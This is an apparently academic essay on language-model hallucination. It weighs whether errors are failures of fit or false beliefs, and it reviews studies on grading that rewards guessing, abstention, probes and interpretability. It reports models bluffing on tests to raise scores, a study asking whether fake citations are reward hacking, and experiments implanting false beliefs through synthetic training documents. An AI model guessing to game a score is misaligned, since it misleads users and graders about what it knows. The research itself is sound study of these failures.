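Search can correct the name of the mayor without changing the weights. It adds a recent news report to the function's input text, which makes the new name the probable continuation, so the same function now suits the task.

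### An exam that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not gone further because of how developers grade models. On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

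A penalty for errors changes this. If each error costs 3 points, the same guess earns

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6,

so it is better to abstain. In general, if an error costs *L* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). For a penalty of 3, this is 75%.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a helpful answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four other widely used tests for the same reason. It adds that when developers train a model on one of them, a set of school mathematics problems, any reply without the right number earns no reward. The grading then changes the model's weights directly, instead of only influencing which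 model a company releases.

The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions twice, first with no mention of scoring and then after being told that only correct answers would earn credit, and that it should therefore make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
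| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the note, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but was wrong nearly four times as often. The note made GPT-5-mini answer nearly all the questions it had declined. This raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right, close to the odds in the example above. Guessing raised the model's accuracy, but with 3 points off for an error, each extra answer would have lowered its score by about 2.6 points on average.

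The experiment is good evidence for treating hallucination as a failure of fit. GPT-5-mini had the same weights throughout, so it computed the same function, but one added sentence more than tripled its errors. Those wrong answers would be hallucinations to someone who wanted the facts, but on an exam with instructions to guess, they are what the model was supposed to produce.

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff, and refer to a test-taker's "beliefs" about the correct answer. In the proof, these beliefs are only a probability distribution over possible answer keys. The comparison makes the argument easier to follow, but the argument would work without it. Egan thinks a gloss should relate to a theory in the same way.

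### One invented case, two uses

A model writes a paragraph in which a lawyer cites *Harlow v. Denby Rail*, a nonexistent 1987 decision that a railway must compensate passengers for missed connections. The citation is a serious error if a lawyer puts the paragraph in a brief, but not if a novelist uses it in a courtroom scene.

Two people who want different things usually type different requests, so the model receives different inputs. But suppose they type the same request and receive the same paragraph. The two computations are then identical, including every state inside the model, yet only one of the results is a mistake. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot handle cases like this, because it classifies replies as valid or invalid using only the request and the reply. In their example, someone asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about cellphones.

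*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

Definitions of hallucination differ over whether fiction counts. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, define a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs, which on a literal reading would include most fiction. Kalai and colleagues (2025) make an exception for requests for fiction. The standard for summaries is different again. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, gives the example of a summary that says China has started trials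 of a COVID-19 vaccine when the original document doesn't mention any. Even if the statement is true, and so would be a good answer to a question about vaccines, many researchers would call it a hallucination in a summary.

If the task determines what counts as a failure, someone or something has to determine the task. Several standards could do this, and they give different results even for Ana Petrov's birthday. Under the pretraining standard, a false date is not a failure if the model gave it a suitable probability. A test that grades only accuracy counts a false date and "I don't know" as equal failures. The 2026 paper reports that OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A lawyer facing sanctions would agree with that order but would put the wrong answer much further below the other two.

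The user's request seems the best guide to whether a single reply fits, because it is usually what separates a legal brief from a novel. But suppose a dishonest lawyer asks for a fake precedent to mislead a judge. The reply fits his request, yet the brief still contains a false statement about the law. Whether that statement is true depends on what its words mean and what courts have decided, not on what the lawyer wanted. An account of fit therefore explains when a reply has failed its user, but it takes the truth or falsity of sentences for granted.

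A realist like Shea would look to training, since he holds that learning from feedback is one way a system can acquire a function. This works fairly well for a model that developers rewarded for true answers, but it doesn't distinguish the novelist's paragraph from the lawyer's, because the same training produced both.

### How often current models hallucinate

Reported hallucination rates vary enormously, partly because they are percentages of different things. In the 2026 paper's SimpleQA results, with no mention of scoring, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 37%. The published scores imply that the two models were wrong on almost the same share of all questions, about 28% for Gemini and 30% for Claude. But Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions, while Gemini declined almost none. As a result, Gemini gave a false answer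 to nearly all of the questions it didn't get right, and Claude to about half.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, uses the second kind of percentage. The website Live in the Future lists the hallucination rates on this test as 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and answered 86% of the other 43% wrongly, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions.

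Rates have since fallen a long way. Voss reports that on version 1.1 of the test, which Artificial Analysis updated in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. If the new version calculates the rate the same way, the model gave false answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article about independent tests of OpenAI's model, also reports a significant drop in hallucinations.

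OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, test for hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. These tests help show whether a new model repeats the failures that people complained about. They don't measure how often ordinary answers are false, because users don't flag answers at random and may not notice the most convincing falsehoods.

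Errors in the tests start to matter as hallucination rates fall. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of its questions have problems, such as ambiguous wording or websites that give conflicting answers. Graders also have to decide what counts as abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether open models follow stated scoring rules, includes an automatic check that treats a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure". "I'm not sure, but I think it was March 7" would count as an abstention under this check, though another grader might mark it wrong.

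### What would reduce the errors

If hallucinations are failures of fit, developers have to change the function, the text it takes in, or the task they use it for, rather than look for a faulty part. The right change depends on the mismatch. Search should help with a new mayor or an obscure birthday, but not with counting letters, because the word is already in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues make this point about search, and add that if models are graded only on accuracy, guessing still improves their expected score whenever search finds nothing.

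The account also predicts that an effective remedy can look worse on a test that measures only accuracy. The 2026 paper tried a simple remedy in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A company that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. With 1 point off for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

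No single penalty for errors would suit every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing how many people an elevator can carry. They propose that tests state the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. They admit that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a model something outside a test. A model that did well on such tests would still have to work out from an ordinary request how much an error would matter.

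Their own results also suggest that stating the penalty is not enough. When the rules corresponded to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models they tested scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" every time. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A model can learn to say "I don't know" more often and still answer when it is less than 75% likely to be right, which is the distinction in the title *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

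Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to missing facts and to grading that rewards guesses, but they do not measure the two separately. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to do so by comparing requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no answer. A model has about equally little to retrieve in both cases, but an honest reply would be different. If rewards are the main cause, changing them should reduce fake citations even if the model learns no new facts, whereas search will probably do more if the main cause is missing facts.

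Penalizing errors in training can also stop a model from learning. Many training methods sample several replies to a question and make the better ones more likely. If errors are penalized so heavily that a model says "I don't know" every time, all its replies score 0, and none is better than the others. The model then stops learning from that question, even if it could have learned the answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes this kind of collapse and proposes a repair. *I-CALM* (2026) encourages a model to abstain without changing its weights.

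All these remedies depend on the model abstaining in the right cases, which it can do only if something in its computation varies with how likely its answer is to be correct. The double check gives a rough external signal of this kind, because two independent guesses at Ana Petrov's birthday will almost never agree, while two answers about Einstein's almost always will.

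## Whether hallucinations are false beliefs

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal that it is guessing, but won't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Suppose the bridge in a town called Orsa opened in 1913, and a language model gives the year as 1931. If it gives 1931 however often and in whatever words people ask, they will naturally say that it believes the bridge opened in 1931. If it gives a different year each time, that description seems wrong, even though its first answer was just as false. Both the stable answer and the guess may be failures of fit, but that leaves open whether either expresses a false belief.

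### What a false belief would require

A guidebook that misprints the year contains a false sentence, but nobody thinks the guidebook has a false belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about true information. People can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. Finding a wrong year in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model has a false belief.

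In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four conditions for calling it belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on subjects where the model should do well, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why it does well.
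- **Coherence:** if the model marks "the bridge opened in 1931" as true, it marks "the bridge did not open in 1931" as false, and rewording a sentence does not change its mark.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the marks in the same way whether the sentence is about bridges, birthdays or arithmetic.
- **Use:** the marks affect what the model outputs. If researchers change the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain.

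On this account, a false belief is an exception in a mostly accurate system. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the accuracy condition to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, under which an interpreter begins by assuming that a speaker is right about most things. Egan similarly holds that mistakes require a background of success.

Researchers usually look for such marks with a probe, a small separate classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and predicts something from them, such as whether a sentence is true. A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had been right about more than 80% of a set of common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had been detecting something that correlated with truth in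 the original sentences but was not truth itself.

The use condition is easier to test in a game. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes a small model that researchers trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations alone, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. After such an edit, a state that normally matches the game's actual position no longer does, and the model picks moves for a different position.

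That fits Harding's (2023) definition of misrepresentation in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. For Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern could misrepresent. It misrepresents when it leads the rest of the system to process an input as though the input had a property it lacks. In one example, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb.

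Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions for representation, none of which mentions misrepresentation. He also objects to tying representation to success. Someone who always lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map of Toronto. Her failure comes from misusing a correct map, and a language model's false answer might likewise come from misusing correct information.

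Goldstein and Levinstein add that beliefs require stable dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that language models have internal states with truth conditions, but inconclusive evidence about whether the models' behavior is stable enough for belief.

A deflationist could accept nearly all of these conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a belief-like state has to be useful to the people interpreting the model, and they include uniformity mainly for that reason. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, so whether a pattern misrepresents depends on that task. Neither Harding nor Herrmann and Levinstein try to show that a state would be false regardless of anyone's interests. A state could be false in that sense only if it had its own standard of correctness.

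### Whether training supplies the standard

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a belief is correct only if it is true. If a man falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, his belief is defective, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. If he only imagined it, his imagining would not be defective just because it was false. They grant that language models have states that represent the world and ask whether any of these states are supposed to be true.

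Hofweber and colleagues argue that after pretraining alone, no hallucinations are false beliefs. Pretraining adjusts a model's states to help it predict text. If most documents give 1931 as the year a bridge opened, a state that represents the bridge as opening in 1931 fulfills its function perfectly, even if the date is wrong. The same holds if the model has a detailed picture of the world, because that picture need only be useful for prediction, not true. Post-training may give the states the further function of being true when people rate the model's answers partly for truthfulness and developers use the ratings to adjust its weights. Hofweber and colleagues think that choosing the training text for its truth, or connecting a model to a camera, might also give its states this function.

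Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion from theories of content like Shea's. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. Feedback that rewards factual answers gives the model the ultimate function of producing true statements, so its false statements are misrepresentations. The model can have this function even if it is rarely right, just as a prey animal's alarm can have the function of signaling predators even if it is usually false. They also hold that a model's states can refer to enriched uranium "irrespective of any interpreter's gloss". Most people have never been near enriched uranium and think about it only because others have told them of it, and training text connects a model to uranium in much the same way.

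If this is right, some hallucinations are errors in the realist's sense. But as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, raters can reward only what they take to be true. Suppose the raters check answers against the misprinted guidebook, so they reward 1931 and penalize 1913. The rewards always follow the raters' opinion, and match the truth only when the raters are right. If the history of rewards fixes the function, the function seems to be to say what raters accept, and answering 1931 fully achieves that.

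A realist could reply that the developers asked the raters to reward true answers, so the raters made a mistake when they rewarded 1931. This is reasonable, but the standard then comes from the developers' purpose, much as the museum counter's standard comes from the staff. Egan need not deny that people can build a device for a purpose and find that it fails.

If a model has the function of producing true statements, it fails when it outputs the false sentence "the bridge opened in 1931". But it doesn't follow that any state inside the model represents the bridge as opening in 1931. To find out whether one does, researchers have to examine how the model produced the sentence.

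### One false year, three models

Three models could all answer, for different reasons, that the Orsa bridge opened in 1931, when it actually opened in 1913. The first learned from text in which nearly every document copied a guidebook's misprint, so its answer is a stored error. The second learned from text that hardly mentions the bridge, so its answer is a guess. Something in the third model's activations favors 1913, but the model still tends to output 1931, so the signal for the correct date goes unused. Further tests would distinguish these three cases.

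| Test | Stored error | Guess | Unused signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the year 30 times | 1931 nearly every time | many different years | mostly 1931, sometimes 1913 |
| Ask whether people could cross the bridge in 1920 | "no" | "yes" or "no" | "yes" or "no" |
| Score possible years with a probe for truth | 1931 scores highest | no year stands out | 1913 scores highest |

Most tests of factual accuracy would treat the three alike. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticizes such tests for not distinguishing a confidently wrong model from one that was wrong but expressed suitable uncertainty. It proposes judging a response by whether it was appropriate given the information available to the model. This measure is purely behavioral, so developers can use it without deciding whether models have beliefs.

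Hofweber and colleagues suggest a way of measuring how strongly a model believes something, if it believes anything. They ask it whether *p* is the case and add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes, *as*(*p*), and all the ways of saying no, *ds*(*p*). The strength of the belief is then

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

Suppose a model, asked whether a bridge opened in 1931, gives a probability of 0.6 to yes, 0.2 to no and 0.2 to evasive replies. Excluding the evasive replies, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the same method gave a credence of 0.5 for 1913, the two would add up to 1.25, although the bridge cannot have opened in both years. A mismatch that large would be a reason to doubt that the model has a settled belief about when the bridge opened. The method depends on what the model is disposed to answer, so it could also miss an internal signal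 that favors 1913.

### Stored errors

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares false answers that draw on what a model has learned about a subject with false answers that do not. A model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions the two together. If asked where Brenda Johnston was born, it may answer "Portland" even though it has learned little or nothing about her.

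They gave each of two open models 12,293 prompts of this kind. To classify a false answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the place where the model predicts the next word, and measured how much the predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, the false answer counted as "associated" with the subject. One of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers and 1% of answers about those with the fewest.

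Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. Cheang and colleagues point out that this is partly a result of how they sorted the errors, but interventions on other parts of the computation gave the same result. Methods for detecting false answers from LLaMA's internal states scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated errors but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

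Associated errors are good candidates for false beliefs because, like false beliefs, they have no internal sign that they are false. A woman who has read the misprinted guidebook recalls 1931 just as she recalls correct dates. But an association is not enough for a belief. A model that outputs "Chicago" because the word is generally associated with Obama's name might still answer "Hawaii" when someone asks for the state where he was born. It would then have no single belief about his birthplace that could be false.

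Researchers can test for more than association by deliberately creating stored errors. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial documents that presented a false claim as true. They then checked whether the claim affected answers to questions several steps removed from it, whether it survived when they challenged the model, and whether probes could tell it apart from ordinary knowledge. Claims implanted this way often behaved much like genuine knowledge, more so than claims introduced by prompting or by directly editing the model's weights. But claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were brittle, and probes could distinguish them from ordinary knowledge.

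These experiments come closest to showing a false belief in a language model, since they test for coherence and use as well as repetition. Even the failures are what one would expect of beliefs, because people also struggle to accept claims that conflict with most of what they know. However, the researchers wrote many documents to support each false claim from different angles, and a misprint in a few guidebooks that a model was trained on may affect its other answers much less.

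### Guesses

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, separated repeated errors from scattered ones by asking four open models each trivia question 30 times. They called a model consistently incorrect on a question if it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, and labeled the question "many answers" if it gave more than ten different answers. They trained probes to recognize each group from the activations behind a single answer. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for "many answers" but only between 0.59 and 0.67 for consistent errors. As in Cheang and colleagues' experiments, stable errors were much harder to detect inside a model than guesses.

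A guess of 1931 doesn't meet the conditions for belief, because nothing in the model favored 1931 over other years before it produced the guess, and in a new conversation it may well give another year. Within one conversation, though, a guess can look like a belief. Once the model has output 1931, that year is part of its input, and it may go on to say that the bridge was built after the First World War, an effect researchers call snowballing. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs would have to be over time, so their conditions do not clearly exclude a belief that lasts only until the conversation ends. But the model would have acquired that belief from its own answer, so the belief cannot explain why the model gave that answer.

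Models guess about some names and decline to answer about others. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in Google's Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many components, few of which are active at once. They counted a basketball player, movie, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. One component was active almost only for known names, such as *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only for unknown ones, such as the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

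They then changed the strength of these components while asking the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model decline nearly every time, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but the model then invented an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a made-up player called Wilson Brown.

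*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features leads the model to decline questions about people, and features that respond to familiar names switch this group off. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model had little information about his papers.

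This fits Harding's definition of misrepresentation well, since the rest of the system processes the name as though the model could recall the relevant facts. But if the "known name" state is false, it is false about what the model can recall. It does not represent Karpathy as the author of anything, so calling the answer a false belief about his papers would put the error in the wrong place. As with Egan's frog, whether the state is in error at all depends on which content we assign to it. It is mistaken if it represents that the model can supply facts about Karpathy, but accurate if it represents only that his name is familiar.

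### Unused signals

A model may also give a false answer when it has the information for a true one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three open models questions from two standard collections and took six answers to each. They counted a model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong, and they set aside the rest. They then changed the wording around the questions a model had always answered correctly.

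Even an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, together with a single worked example, led to errors on 4% to 12% of these questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but after such an instruction it answered "Arctic fox". When the researchers put three false answers to other questions into the prompt, the models went wrong on 11% to 24%. Different models often went wrong on different questions. Among questions that two models could otherwise answer correctly, and that at least one got wrong under the same kind of prompt, both went wrong on about 10% to 36%. This suggests that most of the errors came from how each model handled the prompt rather than from misinformation they had all learned.

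Simhi and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by adding a sentence that asked for factual answers regardless of problems in the text. Depending on the model and the prompt, this corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly. It corrected at most 3.2% of the errors where the model had seemed to lack the knowledge. "Arctic fox" is a poor candidate for a false belief because the model gives the true answer under most wordings, and on Herrmann and Levinstein's account rewording a question should not change a belief.

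Orgad and colleagues looked for the unused information inside the model. Their best probe read the activations at the answer words, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They used it to choose among the 30 answers to each question. For one model, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question, including some where the model usually gave the wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. They suggest that mechanisms favoring likely text may override mechanisms favoring truth.

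Their title claims more than this result shows. A blood test can show that a woman is pregnant before she has any belief about it. A probe may likewise find information about truth that the model never uses to choose an answer, in which case the signal fails the use condition. The signal also does badly on uniformity. Probes that Orgad and colleagues trained on one collection of factual questions worked to some extent on other factual questions, but on different kinds of task they were rarely more useful than the model's output probabilities. So the evidence does not show that a model that outputs 1931 secretly believes 1913 or is lying.

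Later work has made it less clear that such signals concern truth. If Cheang and colleagues are right, a probe may favor 1913 because the model recalls it more strongly, and the probe works only because what a model recalls strongly is usually true. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) separates two sources of these signals in 12 models by blocking the flow of information from the question's key words. Some signals depend on that flow, while others come from the answer the model generated. A signal that comes only from the question may show that the model is likely to get the bridge's year wrong, but it cannot favor 1913 over 1931, because both are answers to the same question.

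### Bullshit and confabulation

Some writers reject talk of belief for all three kinds of error. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that words like "hallucination" wrongly suggest that something unusual happens when a model outputs a falsehood, since the same process also produces its true statements. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, and conclude that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

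The label "bullshit" suits guesses best. A model that picks a year for a bridge it has no information about is much like Kalai and colleagues' bluffing student. But the label does little to explain error, because on this view a model that correctly gives 1913 is also bullshitting.

The argument also relies on the idea that a system built to predict plausible text cannot be concerned with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring how a system works from what its training rewards. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet people keep track of many facts because this helps them survive and reproduce. Keeping track of facts could also help a model predict text. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments give this reply some support. They found that Gemma has a state that varies with how much it can recall and partly determines whether it invents an answer or declines. The state doesn't track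 whether a particular answer is true, but a model that uses it is not wholly indifferent to the difference between facts and inventions. A defender of the label could answer that real concern for truth takes more than this, and few people would say that Gemma cares about anything.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Alex Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) examine two quick arguments against attributing minds to language models. One is that a model's impressive behavior breaks down when the task changes slightly. The other is that the behavior can be explained by its origin, for instance in the prediction of text. They find neither argument decisive and defend a modest view on which people may attribute states such as belief, if belief is understood in an undemanding way, but should be more cautious about consciousness. The experiments support treating each kind of error separately. Simhi and colleagues'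 rewordings give good reason to deny that Llama believed its Arctic fox answer, but no reason to deny that another model has a stable false belief about something else.

Berberette and colleagues prefer the term "confabulation", which also suits guesses best. The model fills a gap with something plausible, much as a patient with severe memory loss may describe a trip to the market that never happened. But such patients usually believe their stories, so the term still raises the question of whether the model believes what it says. It also suggests damage, whereas a model that guesses is usually working normally. The term does not suit stored errors, since a model that repeats a misprint has not filled a gap.

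Šekrst notes that a model's errors, unlike people's hallucinations, so far correspond to no underlying mental state. The experiments show that different errors correspond to different internal states, but they do not settle whether any of those states is mental.

### When "false belief" is a good description

Egan thinks that when we ascribe a belief to a person, we use a sentence to pick out a cause of behavior. By that standard, a deflationist can say that the model with the stored error believes the Orsa bridge opened in 1931. We can predict from this description that the model will give the same year tomorrow, deny that anyone could cross the bridge in 1920, and calculate that the bridge will be 100 years old in 2031.

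Calling a guess a "false belief" would lead to bad predictions. Someone who relied on that description would expect the model to answer 1931 again, and might search the training text for a misprint that isn't there. If the model has a signal for the right year but doesn't use it, the same description would help predict its usual answer fairly well, but would wrongly suggest that the model lacks the right year. A deflationist therefore has a practical reason to say "false belief" in some cases and avoid it in others, without having to find out which models really have beliefs.

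A realist will ask why the description works so well for the stored error. The model's answers about 1920 and 2031 are both false, but both would be true if the bridge had opened in 1931, and a hundred more answers might fit the same pattern. The obvious explanation is that one state represents the bridge as opening in 1931 and the model draws consequences from it. If the description were merely convenient for its users, its success with new questions would be surprising.

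The deflationist can explain the pattern causally. Training on the misprint produced a state that "Orsa bridge" activates, and that state affects the model's later computations the way its states for other opening dates do. This explains each answer without calling the state false. The realist is right that there has to be a single state with systematic effects, but Egan can agree, since she accepts that vehicles are real.

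The pattern does not show whether the state is about the bridge or about the text. The state might represent that the bridge opened in 1931, which is false, or that documents give 1931 as the opening year, which is true. In the second case, the model's other answers would correctly report what the documents imply. Pretraining seems to favor the second reading, while training for truthfulness seems to favor the first.

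Researchers could get some evidence by showing the model a reliable photograph of the bridge's opening plaque, which is dated 1913. Suppose the model then answered 1913 to every question about the bridge's age but still answered 1931 when asked what the guidebooks say. It would be distinguishing the bridge's age from what documents say about it, which would make it more natural to regard its earlier state as a mistake about the bridge. A deflationist could again describe the change causally, but the choice of content would look less like a matter of the theorist's convenience.

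### Correction and blame

Each description suggests a different remedy. If 1931 is a stored error, developers can train the model on corrected documents or give it a reliable source. Asking it to be careful will probably not help, because nothing inside it marks the year as doubtful. If 1931 is a guess, the model should look the year up or decline to answer. If 1931 reflects an unused signal, changing the prompt or how the system chooses among answers may be enough. Hicks and colleagues worry that the word "hallucination" leads people to try remedies that will not work, but calling all three cases "bullshit" has the same drawback.

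Cheang and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained models to decline questions they had answered wrongly and to keep answering those they had answered correctly. The models learned to decline 82% of the time when the wrong answers were unassociated with the subject, but only 33% of the time when they were associated with it. The training therefore worked much better on guesses than on the errors that most resemble false beliefs.

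The labels also affect whom people blame. We usually excuse a person for a false belief if she had good reason to trust her source, and we don't blame a patient for confabulating. We do blame a bullshitter, because he could have checked or kept quiet. It isn't sensible to blame a language model in that way, so if "bullshit" is an accusation, it has to target the people who trained the model or pass on its answers.

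How much the developers are to blame depends on the kind of error. If a model repeats a misprint that every guidebook contains, its developers have made much the same mistake as a careful reader would. But if it invents a year because the developers rewarded guessing, they could have trained it differently. The lawyer who cites a nonexistent railway case is responsible whatever state the model was in when it produced the name, because a court will expect him to have checked that the case exists.
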